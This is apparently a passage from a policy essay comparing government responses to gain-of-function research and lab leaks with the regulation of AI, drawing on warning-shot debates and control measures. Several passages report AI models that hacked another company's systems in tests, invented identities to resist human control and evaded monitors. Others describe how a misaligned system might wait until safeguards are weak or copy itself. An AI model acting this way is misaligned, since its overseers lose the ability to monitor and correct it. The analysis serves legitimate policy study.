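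Americans have seldom accepted a disease as a security threat for long. Research that Kosal cites found that the public never came to see HIV/AIDS or pandemic influenza that way, and that efforts to present SARS as a security threat were limited, probably because it had little effect in the United States. Domestic laboratory accidents are also hard to present as security threats, because a president who called them a threat to the nation's survival would be accusing agencies he runs and would have to direct the emergency measures at them. A leak from a rival country's laboratory does not create this problem, which may be why the executive order of May 2025 could treat risky research as an urgent danger and blame China and the previous administration for it.

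If the theory is right about enemies, Congress should not readily grant emergency money without one. It has done so for natural outbreaks, though only once they were under way. The new rules after Three Mile Island also show that a government can severely restrict a dangerous activity through ordinary regulation, without declaring an emergency. Security framing therefore explains quick funding and unusual powers better than it explains strict rules.

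The theory is also easy to apply circularly. If a strong response is the only evidence that officials framed a danger successfully, no response could contradict the theory. A fair test would record how officials described a danger before they acted, and then compare dangers they described in similar terms.

### Agencies that oversee themselves

An agency that pays for research gets credit for the discoveries. If it restricts an experiment, it immediately gives up possible discoveries to prevent an accident that probably would not have happened anyway. Suppose that in 2018 an NIH official had to decide whether to send a flu proposal to the HHS panel for enhanced pathogens. Sending it would delay, and might end, a project that NIH's scientific reviewers had already praised. If she didn't send it, she would face no consequences unless something went wrong years later. Even an honest official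 could read an ambiguous definition in the project's favor.

This prediction fits the small number of projects that reached that panel and Defra's decision to give Pirbright shorter licenses rather than withdraw them. Each may have an innocent explanation. For example, closing Pirbright might have left Britain unable to diagnose the next outbreak.

Comparing regulators is more informative. Pirbright faced prosecution only after HSE took over enforcement, and the United States regulated private reactors more strictly than the weapons plants that the Energy Department supervised itself. But the effect of a regulator's independence is hard to isolate, because Britain moved enforcement to HSE just after an outbreak, when Defra would probably have become stricter too.

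A conflict of interest can explain weak oversight, but not why adversaries would get more attention than accidents. An agency with reason to be lenient about safety in its own laboratories has much the same reason to be lenient about locks and staff screening, so self-regulation should lead it to neglect theft as well as accidents. CDC approved two level 4 laboratories with weak perimeters, and if the FBI was right about Ivins, the Army's supervision of its own anthrax researchers failed as a security measure.

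Organizational interest also favors defense against adversaries, because large defense programs create companies and offices that depend on them. In March 2021 the New York Times reported that for most of the previous decade the government had spent nearly half of the national stockpile's budget on anthrax vaccines from one company, Emergent BioSolutions. Biosafety specialists have professional associations, but they have no contracts of that size to defend.

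Such interests should keep budgets high after the original fear has faded. The steady biodefense spending from 2006 to 2013 and the survival of the main programs that buy countermeasures both fit this prediction. The closure of the Homeland Security office for countering weapons of mass destruction does not, because an established office should have had defenders. Organizational interest also explains little about how the spending began. Congress created Project BioShield because few companies wanted to make countermeasures, so the industry that later benefited could hardly have been the main force behind the initial spending.

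### Who pays and who takes the blame

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that the politics of a policy depend on whether its costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. When a few people benefit and everyone shares the cost, as with a vaccine contract, the few organize and the rest hardly notice. A laboratory safety rule has the opposite pattern. Everyone who might have caught an escaped germ benefits slightly without knowing it, while scientists and universities bear the expense and delay. The American Society for Microbiology can speak for the scientists, but the people whom a safety rule saves from infection have no equivalent group.

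Voters also give little credit for prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters in American presidential elections rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Unlike the experiments on intent, this evidence comes from actual elections. It would predict too little prevention of attacks as well as accidents, and the government did spend very little on stopping anyone from making or using a biological weapon.

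The two dangers differ more clearly in who gets blamed. After an attack, most of the anger falls on the attacker, although officials may still have to explain why they did not stop it. After a leak from a government laboratory, the officials in charge are the obvious people to blame. This could make them more careful. But a serious leak is unlikely during any one official's term, and an official who looks for problems may find some that become public. Many officials may therefore find it safer not to look until an accident becomes known, and then to act quickly and visibly.

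CDC's behavior in 2014 fits that description. Its staff had approved their own method for killing anthrax without adequate checks. When the lapses became public that summer, the director closed the laboratories involved and stopped shipments from the agency's high-containment laboratories. Fear of blame also helps explain why institutions conceal problems, as when Texas A&M failed to report an infection and the Energy Department long stayed silent about its reactors.

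This explanation would be much weaker if officials often placed heavy burdens on an influential domestic group before any accident had become public. The ban on funding the creation of mirror organisms came before any accident, but it is a weak counterexample because nobody had made such an organism and few laboratories had money at stake. Britain's requirement that laboratories notify HSE before working with dangerous human pathogens is a better counterexample, since it applied to hundreds of laboratories and was in place before Pirbright. However, earlier British accidents, including the smallpox death in Birmingham in 1978, may have made such rules easier to adopt.

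### Whether officials simply weighed the risks

The rival account does not depend on any of these mechanisms. An unbiased person could have decided to spend heavily on vaccines given what officials knew in 2002. If this account is right, priorities should change when evidence about the risks changes. To some extent they did, after the lapses of 2014 and again after COVID-19.

Officials made much more effort to estimate the risk of bioterrorism than the risk of laboratory accidents. From 2006 the Department of Homeland Security produced regular bioterrorism assessments that ranked agents by the danger they posed. The assessments were poor, and a National Research Council committee advised in 2008 against using them in their existing form. The government also commissioned studies of possible accidents at particular new laboratories, but nothing comparable for high-containment laboratories as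 a whole, even after GAO asked for it. Officials may have believed, perhaps correctly, that accidents were the smaller danger, but they had not studied the risk of accidents enough to know.

The rival account also overlaps with the first explanation. If intent makes harm look larger, that bias could lead an official to sincerely conclude that attacks are the greater risk. The official's statements would be the same whether or not the bias had influenced that conclusion.

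### The explanations against the biological record

The following table compares five episodes with what each explanation would lead one to expect. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Episode | Intent | Security framing | Organizational interest | Costs and blame | Attack judged riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge in biodefense, 2002–2004 | Fits | Fits | Poor fit | Fits | Fits |
| Little American action after SARS escapes, 2003–2004 | Fits | Fits | Partly | Fits | Partly |
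| Refusal to count laboratories, 2009–2013 | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Poor fit |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Poor fit | Partly | Poor fit | Fits | Fits |
| Suspension and ban, 2025–2026 | Partly | Fits | Poor fit | Fits | Partly |

Almost all of the explanations predict the surge after the letters, so it does little to help us choose between them. The 2014 funding pause is more useful. Nobody had intended harm, which counts against intent as the explanation, and the government restricted work that its own agencies had chosen to fund, which counts against organizational interest. Costs and blame can account for the pause, since the lapses had publicly embarrassed federal agencies, but so can a sincere change in officials' view of the risk.

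The two explanations differ in how well they account for the White House's refusal to count laboratories. A government trying to weigh the risks would have had good reason to agree to a count, since it would have cost little and improved later decisions. An official worried about blame might have refused, because a published estimate of the danger would have made the White House answerable for reducing it. The White House did not explain its decision, so that motive is a guess.

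They also differ over why the Trump administration banned funding for research that the Biden administration had chosen to review more strictly. The Trump administration distrusted the health agencies and many of the scientists whom a ban would hurt, so it risked less politically by restricting their work. But it was also publicly certain that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which was a straightforward reason to want stricter rules. Public records cannot establish whether that certainty came from the evidence or from its political convenience.

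Costs and blame explain the five episodes best, though only slightly better than a sincere judgment of risk does. Reasonable fear of another attack explains much of the size of the 2002 budgets, and organizational interest probably helped sustain the funding once companies and offices depended on it. An explanation that combines costs with blame can also fit many outcomes after the fact, and five episodes from one country are a small test of it.

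A harder test would be a serious leak from an American laboratory that had no connection to a foreign rival and employed scientists the administration relied on. If costs and blame matter most, the response should be mild unless the public is angry. If officials are weighing the risks, the response should be about as strict as the evidence warrants, whoever ran the laboratory. The lapses of 2014 came closest to these conditions, and they led to a real but narrow and temporary restriction.

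## The argument from gain-of-function research to AI

Gain-of-function research became a common example in arguments about AI while the United States was still funding it. Nate Soares gave the best-known version of the argument in October 2022, in the LessWrong post *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022). He then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Soares recalled advising people in the effective altruism movement in early 2021 to push for better government policy on biological risks, as practice for AI. He thought they had since achieved almost nothing.

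His argument has three steps:

1. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and governments still did not restrict gain-of-function research.
2. Restricting that research is much easier than restricting AI, because few people profit from it.
3. A warning shot from AI will therefore not bring adequate AI policy.

Soares used "adequate policy" to mean global coordination, such as a worldwide ban, and he expected much less than that. He considered two replies. The first was that AI may need only modest help from governments, a view he said he did not really understand. The second was that sensible advisers may be senior enough to have influence by the time a crisis comes. He had some sympathy for the second, but thought its supporters had to explain why such advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than they had been in 2021.

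### Whether governments failed to act

In 2022 the claim of inaction was roughly right. The United States was still funding the research, and its review process had examined three projects. The claim has been wrong about the United States since July 2026, because the country no longer funds DGOF research, but it is still right about the world as a whole. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson observes in *Caring, the problem within* that restricting this work took 13 years and that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed. HHS's *Joint statement high risk life sciences research* makes only a non-binding invitation to other countries to join the ban. 虎嗅网 reported in September 2026 that no government had passed a law even against research on mirror organisms, which almost nobody is trying to make.

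The American ban also came more than six years after the pandemic began. That delay might be tolerable in a field where the dangerous experiments change slowly, but AI changes quickly. Six years separate GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could write passable paragraphs, from the models that broke into another company's systems during a test in 2026. If a government took as long to respond to an AI disaster, the technology it regulated would be very different from the one that caused the disaster.

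Soares had pictured success as expert advisers gaining influence, but the ban began with an order from a president who distrusted much of the scientific establishment and blamed a Chinese laboratory for the pandemic. Some scientists who had wanted tighter rules for years were unsure what the new ones prohibited. The episode shows that a government can act forcefully but imprecisely after a disaster, and Soares could fairly say that regulating AI requires precision.

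Two objections to the claim that governments failed to act predate the ban. One is that hardly anyone had tried to persuade them. Soares wrote of "valiant effort", but one commenter on his post knew of no effective altruist project aimed at gain-of-function research, and another said that even the movement's biosecurity specialists mostly worked on other things. If they were right, the lack of a ban in 2022 is weak evidence of how governments respond to sustained pressure.

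The other objection is that officials never saw COVID-19 as a warning about laboratories. Fabian Schimpf, another commenter, pointed out that the official account was that the virus arose naturally, which gave governments no particular reason to restrict research. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, answered that governments had also neglected vaccine technology, which protects against natural viruses too. The evidence for this is mixed, since Congress dropped most of a proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but the main programs that buy and develop countermeasures have grown. Later policy on gain-of-function research supports Schimpf's objection, because the administration that imposed a ban was the one most convinced that the virus had leaked from a laboratory.

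### Profits and national security

Soares described the interests behind gain-of-function research as "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". This is unkind to the researchers, but he was right that the research has little commercial interest behind it. The government funds most of the work and can stop much of it by withdrawing that funding. The leading AI companies raise their own capital, so a funding ban would have little effect on them. Restricting them requires a law or some other binding rule, which they can afford to lobby against.

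The history of other bans gives him some support. Kaj Sotala recalled in the comments that the philosopher Anders Sandberg had studied the subject and concluded that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. The examples were chemical weapons, which had lost much of their military value; human cloning; and CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer and had good substitutes. AI does not fit this pattern because a great many people want it.

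But private ownership does not always protect an industry from strict regulation. American regulators were stricter with private reactors than the Energy Department was with its own weapons plants, and chemical companies face permanent accident rules. If governments are most lenient toward dangerous work that serves their own purposes, their leniency toward AI would depend on how much they come to rely on it for defense and intelligence. Profit would then be a smaller obstacle to regulating AI than Soares supposed, and military usefulness would be a larger one.

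One commenter, LawrenceC, found hope in AI's importance to national security. He thought the US government took AI more seriously than COVID-19 because of China, and that AI was a less partisan issue. The day after Soares published his post, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, at considerable cost to American chipmakers. The government was clearly willing to override profits in AI when it saw a security reason, and it had done nothing comparable about gain-of-function research.

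But the chip rules targeted a rival. They slow Chinese developers without making an American system any less likely to escape its developers' control. Another commenter, quanticle, doubted that it would help for the United States to build a dangerous system before China did. A third, jacob_cannell, gave the example of the atomic bomb, which governments raced to build after scientists warned them of its enormous power.

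A shock from a rival can lead a government to spend much more. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts that after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress passed a large education act within a year, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. The money was meant to help the United States catch up. Treating AI as a security matter thus makes a strong response more likely, but that could just as easily mean faster development as tighter control.

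### Whether one failure predicts another

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied to Soares that governments are large and inconsistent, so one that fails to restrict gain-of-function research might still manage AI, even if AI is the harder task. He described COVID-19 as a single example and suggested keeping perhaps a 10 percent hope of sensible government action on AI. Another commenter, Vaniver, objected that failure at an easy task is surely some evidence of failure at a hard one. Kokotajlo's defenders agreed but thought the evidence was weak.

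Invented numbers can illustrate how strongly a government's handling of gain-of-function research indicates its ability to control dangerous technology. Suppose a government is equally likely to be good or bad at controlling such technology, and that after a pandemic a good one restricts the research 60 percent of the time and a bad one 20 percent. The chance that the government is a good one then falls from 50 to 33 percent if it doesn't restrict the research and rises to 75 percent if it does. A late ban with partisan motives is weaker evidence, because a bad government might well have imposed one too. If a bad government would do so 40 percent of the time, the chance rises only to 60 percent.

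Anyone who lost hope for AI policy because of what governments had failed to do by 2022 should therefore have regained some hope in 2026. How much depends on whether the ban reflects governments' ability to manage dangerous technology or an unusual political moment.

Kokotajlo asked for other cases in which governments had done well, and offered two. One was the Y2K bug, a flaw in how computers stored dates that threatened failures on January 1, 2000. Governments and companies largely fixed it in time, but they had a firm deadline and a known remedy, and nobody profited from leaving it alone. The other was the ban on biological weapons, a doubtful success because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and kept making anthrax.

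The slow spread of nuclear weapons is a better example, because many governments wanted them. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop others from getting them and had the power to press them. A commenter, Mau, thought a few governments might similarly control AI, because the most advanced chips depend on suppliers in a handful of countries. But the nuclear powers kept their own arsenals. A similar arrangement for AI would leave the strongest systems with the governments and companies that already had them, and any of them could produce misaligned AI.

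### A disaster traced to an industry

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, a LessWrong post written against a similar argument by the writer David Chapman, mainly contends that COVID-19 may be the wrong model for an AI disaster because nobody could prove who was responsible. It proposes Three Mile Island as a better comparison, since strict nuclear rules followed an accident that had not clearly killed anyone. A nuclear accident gives the public an industry to blame. If people could blame a large technology company for millions of deaths, the post argues, politicians would compete to condemn it and AI research would nearly halt. The response might resemble the one to September 11, with new agencies, large budgets and much misdirected effort.

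The comparison is useful but limited. It also fits Pirbright, where investigators traced the escaped virus to one site and the government soon changed the regulator. But regulation can be slow even when it is clear who was responsible. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, and everyone knew which company owned the plant. Congress responded in 1986 with a law on emergency planning and public reporting of hazardous chemicals, but it did not require plants to prevent such accidents until 1990, and the detailed rules followed in 1996. Some of the delay may be because the disaster happened in India.

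Commenters on the LessWrong post raised two further difficulties. One commenter imagined a nuclear explosion that some experts blame on an AI system and others on human hackers, terrorists or poor security. A year later the evidence might point to AI, but the public would have lost interest. Another noted that nuclear regulation had applied to civilian power while military work largely escaped it. After an AI disaster, Congress might likewise heavily restrict commercial products while defense projects continued.

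An AI disaster that people could trace and survive might also teach the wrong lesson. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue this in *Will there be warning shots?*, the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy mistake first, so any visible disaster would probably come from a much weaker system. The public might conclude from such a disaster that software needed better testing. Bensinger made a related point in 2022, saying that a virus that might have leaked is much closer to one that did than a weak AI system's blunder is to a superintelligence with aims of its own.

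This argument depends on a sharp divide between weak systems and overwhelming ones. If abilities grow more gradually, some systems may be capable enough to reveal hostile aims but too weak to achieve them. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes developers catching such a system, one that is both technically impressive and plainly misaligned. A model that occasionally writes insecure code, or talks about escaping when a user prompts it to, would convince few people. On this account, a warning shot can be useful without killing anyone, but the paper's author does not claim that developers are likely to get one.

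Several writers have concluded that nobody should plan around warning shots. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers AI-caused pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that none would produce an appropriate response. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects to hoping for them, because the purpose of safety work is to prevent disasters. Both are sound reasons to prepare policies in advance. But neither shows that a disaster would have no effect, and Congress may well respond to one by hurriedly passing a bill that someone drafted years before.

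### Effects on developers

Warning shots might influence AI companies more than governments. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied to Soares that he had never expected them to lead to much government policy. He hoped they would influence companies already sensitive to the risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, expected a clear demonstration of danger to lead to more alignment research and to help people who wanted companies to adopt particular safety techniques. He agreed with Soares that such a demonstration could not replace a technical solution.

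AI companies can act within days, without waiting for a legislature, and they understand their own systems better than officials do. In a small precedent from biology, flu researchers voluntarily stopped the ferret experiments for about a year, well before the government paused any funding. Those researchers had little money at stake and few competitors. An AI company that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers and staff, so a voluntary pause could end sooner unless a government requires every company to observe it.

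Two commenters put rough numbers on these hopes:

| Step | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot happens | Under 10% | 75% |
| People respond as hoped | 80% move resources to alignment and slow down | 50% have a good plan, 35% have the influence to carry it out |
| The response is enough | 70% | 5% |
| All steps together | Under 6% | 0.7% |

Both men called these quick guesses, and they were not estimating quite the same thing. Lifland thought a warning shot so likely because he counted any event that frightened people about AI. Larsen was optimistic about the response because he thought machine learning researchers would be easier to persuade than governments. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, offered to bet against Larsen and disputed his figure of about 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI. The largest gap is in the last step, whether the response would be enough.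 The history of biology is little help there, because no biological policy has had to solve an open technical problem to succeed.

### A ban as practice

*Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* turns Soares's 2021 advice into a more specific proposal. It suggests that people worried about AI campaign against gain-of-function research partly to learn how to get a ban. Even if they failed, they would learn what doesn't work. Mistakes would also do less harm than in AI, where a clumsy campaign could antagonize the industry or give one party a reputation as the anti-AI party, which might lead the other party to oppose regulation on principle.

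The post's author acknowledged a vague memory of leading biosecurity experts saying there were easier ways to reduce biological risk, and suspected that they gave a ban low priority because they weren't thinking of it as practice for AI. A campaign run as practice could therefore have taken effort away from better biosecurity measures. The author wanted the two groups to work through this question together before anyone committed to a campaign.

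The ban of 2026 was a poor test of the idea. The White House took the decisive steps, and its effective measure was an order to agencies that fund research, which has little power over companies that fund their own. Arguments about Wuhan, Anthony Fauci and the health agencies had also divided the parties for years before the ban, contrary to the hope expressed in the proposal that the subject would stay out of party politics.

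The ban may still help AI campaigners in a way the proposal did not cover. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), Joe Borelli, a Republican and former minority leader of the New York City Council, cites the ban as evidence that President Trump will step in when scientists misjudge harms and benefits. Four years earlier, Soares had cited the lack of a ban to argue that governments would fail on AI. Borelli wants his party to act, and he asks for mandatory reports of AI incidents and a way to set "speed limits" on development. But he rejects a comparable ban on AI, and he thinks pacing American companies will be futile unless China slows down too.

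### The Select Agent Program as a model for AI

The rules for select agents may be a more practical precedent than a funding ban, because they also bind private companies. In *Catching bugs*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) examined what AI regulators could learn from these rules. They were most interested in the requirement that a laboratory get permission before it starts its research, while most licensing systems apply only when a company sells or uses a product. An AI system might also do harm before release, if someone steals it or it becomes misaligned during training.

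They judged the program a success overall, citing the registrations it had suspended or revoked. Laboratories also need special approval for a few kinds of experiment, such as making a select agent resistant to a drug. Between 2014 and 2021, laboratories submitted 113 requests. Of these, 20 met the definition of a restricted experiment, and officials refused 8 of those.

These numbers show that the program refused some requests, but not how many accidents it prevented. The study also relied on interviews with three former CDC officials, who had reason to view the program favorably. GAO, which had examined the program more closely, found that the program fell short on every criterion GAO used.

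Anderson-Samways and Acharya criticized the list at the center of the program. A list works when experts know which organisms are dangerous and how to contain them, but it works badly for organisms that nobody has made yet. In 2010 a National Research Council committee considered replacing the list with predictions based on an organism's genes, and concluded that predictions reliable enough for regulation were decades away, if not more than a century. AI regulators have a similar problem, since developers often cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. A company that knows the questions on a fixed test can also train its model to pass.

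The study preferred Canada's system, which requires a license for work with dangerous pathogens generally and a plan for handling the risks of research, including research that alters an organism. Canada also keeps a list of especially sensitive agents, but they account for only 0.2 percent of the regulated work. For AI, the study suggested a similar mix of standard checks for known dangers and case-by-case judgment for the rest. It said that slowing or pausing development might be necessary where nobody can judge the risk. It also warned that a government would find it harder to hire AI experts than microbiologists.

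Copying the Select Agent Program for AI would probably take a new law. LawAI's legal memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the program among the "somewhat less promising" existing government powers.

The program's history also bears on Soares's conclusion. Within a year of the anthrax letters, Congress extended the program to cover possession of dangerous pathogens, so a warning shot did produce binding rules for research in both private and public laboratories. But that warning shot was an attack, as the priority claim would predict. Anderson-Samways and Acharya inferred that equally strict rules for AI research might not come until after a similar shock.

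### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

In both gain-of-function research and AI, the people who understand the danger best are often those doing the work, and many of them believe the work is needed for protection. Experts in both fields disagree widely about the size of the risk. Regulators struggle to define dangerous research without including a lot of harmless research. If a country restricts its own scientists, the work may move abroad.

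The differences point in both directions:

| | Gain-of-function research | Advanced AI | Controlling AI is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Mostly publicly funded scientists | Mostly large private companies | Harder |
| Who wants it | A small research field | Companies, investors, armed forces and ordinary users | Harder |
| What it requires | Skills and equipment that many laboratories have | For the most capable models, large numbers of scarce chips | Easier |
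| How people trace harm | Genetic evidence and laboratory records | Records of what a system did | Easier, if companies share them |
| How people stop it | Quarantine, vaccines and immunity | Switching it off, unless it has copied itself elsewhere | Uncertain |
| How it reacts to safeguards | It may evolve, but cannot plan | It might look for ways around them | Harder |

Harm should often be easier to trace in AI than in biology. It can be hard to tell which laboratory a virus came from, and even good genetic evidence left doubts about the source of the anthrax letters. An AI company can keep a record of every command its system gave. But the company holds those records, much as Chinese authorities held the records from Wuhan, and it would have reasons to keep them private after a disaster. A rule requiring companies to store these records with an outside body would therefore have to be in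 place before the disaster.

Whether people could contain an AI system depends on its abilities. An escaped virus needs no plan to spread, and nobody can recall it. An ordinary AI system is safer than a virus because it stops when its operators cut the power. But cutting the power would not stop a system that had copied itself to other computers, and unlike a virus, such a system might notice that people were searching for it. The comparison with a laboratory leak therefore exaggerates the danger from weak systems and may understate it for very capable ones.

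### Accident or adversary

The argument from laboratory accidents depends on people regarding misaligned AI as an accident. The misalignment would be accidental in origin, because the developers did not intend the system's aims. But the system could deceive its operators or disable their monitoring, choosing those steps because they defeat attempts to control it. Officials would then be facing something that acts like an opponent, whether or not it has intentions in a human sense.

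If states saw misaligned AI as an adversary, the claim that they prioritize adversaries over accidents would imply that they would give it plenty of attention, and might even overreact. This is the opposite of what people usually conclude from the claim.

There is little direct evidence of how officials or the public would classify such a system. Borelli calls recent incidents AI's own "lab leaks", which suggests accidents, but within a few lines he describes models that hacked another company on their own initiative and invented false identities to resist human control, which suggests intent. His main remedies, incident reports and brakes on development, are ones people would choose for accidents. Ames and Fiske found that people overestimated harm when it was intended, but their experiments concerned human wrongdoers, so they cannot show whether a machine's apparent intent would have the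 same effect.

People might also blame an AI disaster on a human. Habryka expected that some would decide that the company's chief executive was evil and that the case held no general lesson. Governments may do the same. According to Nextgov, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned of misuse by "malicious actors" who could use AI to make pathogens. A government used to thinking about such people might suspect a foreign saboteur when a system misbehaved, and could spend months looking for one.

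Each view would lead to different policies. If misaligned AI is an accident, the developer is responsible, and the natural measures are testing, licensing, incident reports and liability for damage. These measures work best when failures are random. If three independent safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, all three will miss the same action only once in a thousand. But a system that can tell when each safeguard is weak may wait until all three will fail, and then the one-in-a-thousand estimate no longer holds. Fouchier's estimate for his laboratory had a milder form of this flaw.

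Treating misaligned AI as an adversary would correct that mistake, because security specialists assume that an opponent will look for the weakest point. They would test whether a system behaves differently when it has no sign of being monitored, and would not simply trust its reports of its own actions. But this view also has drawbacks. Governments often respond to an enemy by building up their own strength, which here could mean building more capable AI. They also keep secrets from enemies, and as with the Select Agent Program, that secrecy could stop developers from learning from each other's accidents. Blaming the AI could also reduce pressure on the company that built it, just as anger after an attack falls mostly on the attacker.

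The closest biological parallel to a capable misaligned AI system may be an attack by a trusted insider who knows the safeguards, rather than a leak or a foreign attack. Bruce Ivins was such an attacker if the FBI was right about him. Laboratories later began to screen and monitor insiders. The equivalent for AI would be to give each system only the access its task requires, keep records that it cannot alter, and have someone else approve its most dangerous actions. Those precautions make sense whether officials think of the system as faulty equipment or as an enemy.

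## Whether AI policy so far follows the pattern

When Soares drew his lesson from gain-of-function research in 2022, there was little AI policy to check it against. By December 2026 there was enough to test three expectations based on the biological record. The first is that governments would aim new agencies and money first at people who might misuse AI, such as terrorists and foreign spies. The second is that they would leave accidents, including harm from misaligned AI, mostly to developers' own rules. The third is that they would act more forcefully on accidents only after one had happened and everyone could see whose fault it was.

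Any of these expectations could turn out to be wrong. The one about timing would be wrong if a legislature passed a law addressing loss of control before any serious incident. If governments left both accidents and misuse to voluntary rules, that would show a general reluctance to regulate AI rather than a preference for fighting adversaries.

### What the institutes study

The best support comes from the American government's AI institute. The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department in 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to check foreign AI systems for back doors. Loss of control of AI was not among the examples. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the administration's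 wider aim as winning the AI race, particularly against China, and removing regulation it thought stood in the way.

Britain had made a similar change four months earlier, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on crime and national security, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

Despite its name, Britain's institute is concerned with more than criminals. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, is about whether people can still supervise AI systems. It reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated test environments, the models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The stated remit of South Korea's institute, which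 opened in November 2024, includes loss of control, alongside technical failures and human misuse.

There appears to be no public breakdown of these institutes' budgets between misuse and misaligned AI, so they can only be compared by their mandates and published research. On that evidence, only the American institute clearly fits the pattern.

Even the American mandate can be explained without assuming bias, because the evidence for loss of control was weak in 2025. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could let an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of its authors separately rated whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole property, and would hold outside the laboratory.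 No study did well on the last criterion, and the studies of self-copying contradicted each other.

The review's overall verdict was that loss of control was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of losing control. Three of its six authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. But the review covered only systems available up to mid-2025, before the incidents of 2026.

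An official who knew those studies could reasonably have put weapons and hacking first. But Uuk and colleagues warn that loss of control may look less proven than dangers with simpler causes even when it is just as serious. A tester can ask a model for help with a toxin and have a chemist check the answer, but nobody can responsibly run a realistic test in which a model might really escape. An agency that acts only on demonstrable risks will therefore tend to prioritize misuse, whether or not its staff worry more about enemies. Select agent inspectors had a similar problem because they found locks easier to check than safe conduct.

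### Accidents in policy on AI and biology

Policy on AI used in biology is the part of AI policy closest to the biological case, and it too has concentrated on attackers. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other executives and scientists in an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening of online orders for synthetic DNA. According to Nextgov, they were concerned that AI could erode the "knowledge barriers" that have kept bad actors from getting biological weapons.

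GovAI argues that this emphasis has gone too far. AI will speed up biological work and bring in more people, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but have little biosafety training. More experiments by less experienced people should mean more accidents, unless the tools also make each experiment safer. GovAI proposes four steps:

1. Anyone who wants access to the AI models with the riskiest biological abilities would first have to show adequate biosafety.
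2. A central registry would collect accidents and near misses involving AI and biology.
3. Insurers, investors and funders would check biosafety before putting money into a laboratory.
4. Laboratories in which robots run experiments would have containment standards and rules for when to stop for human review.

Requiring a biosafety certificate for access to powerful AI models could cover laboratories that American biosafety rules miss. The private tuberculosis company, for example, might want such a model badly enough to get certified. This would work only while the best models stay under their developers' control, because a company that could download a nearly equivalent model would not need a certificate to use it.

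The registry would build on existing systems, including the Select Agent Program's accident reports. Because that program has a history of secrecy, the registry would have to decide early what to publish.

GovAI's description of policy as focused on misuse is a judgment, not a count of rules or spending. GovAI also accepts that misuse is more severe, which is a good reason to have dealt with it first. Its proposals concern mistakes with germs, most of which could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its developers intended. The proposals show that accidents came second to misuse in one field of AI policy, but they are not evidence about misaligned AI.

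### Loss of control in law before 2026

Governments elsewhere have acted without waiting for an accident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives them a way to comply, and developers who don't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements. Loss of control is one of the four systemic risks listed in the code, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

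California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades human oversight while the company uses it internally. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, note that reportable incidents include loss of control.

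Both laws are strong evidence against the expectation that legislators address accident risks only after a conspicuous accident. They fit the expectation of self-regulation somewhat better. In California, a developer chooses its own precautions, and the state mainly checks that the developer has published and followed them. These requirements are stricter than those most laboratories face under the American biosafety manual, but less strict than the rule that a laboratory must get approval before working with anthrax.

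Congress had also begun to consider loss of control. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would have the Energy Department evaluate how likely AI systems are to cause several kinds of incident, including loss of control. In June 2026, two House members released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. ArcaMax reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the draft because it would override state laws.

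These texts use "loss of control" for very different events. The table shows how each definition might apply to a model that, during a test, breaks into another company's computers but injures no one. The last column is an estimate, not a legal opinion.

| Text | What it covers | Would it cover the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Among other things, a system acting outside its intended scope or pursuing unintended goals | Very likely |
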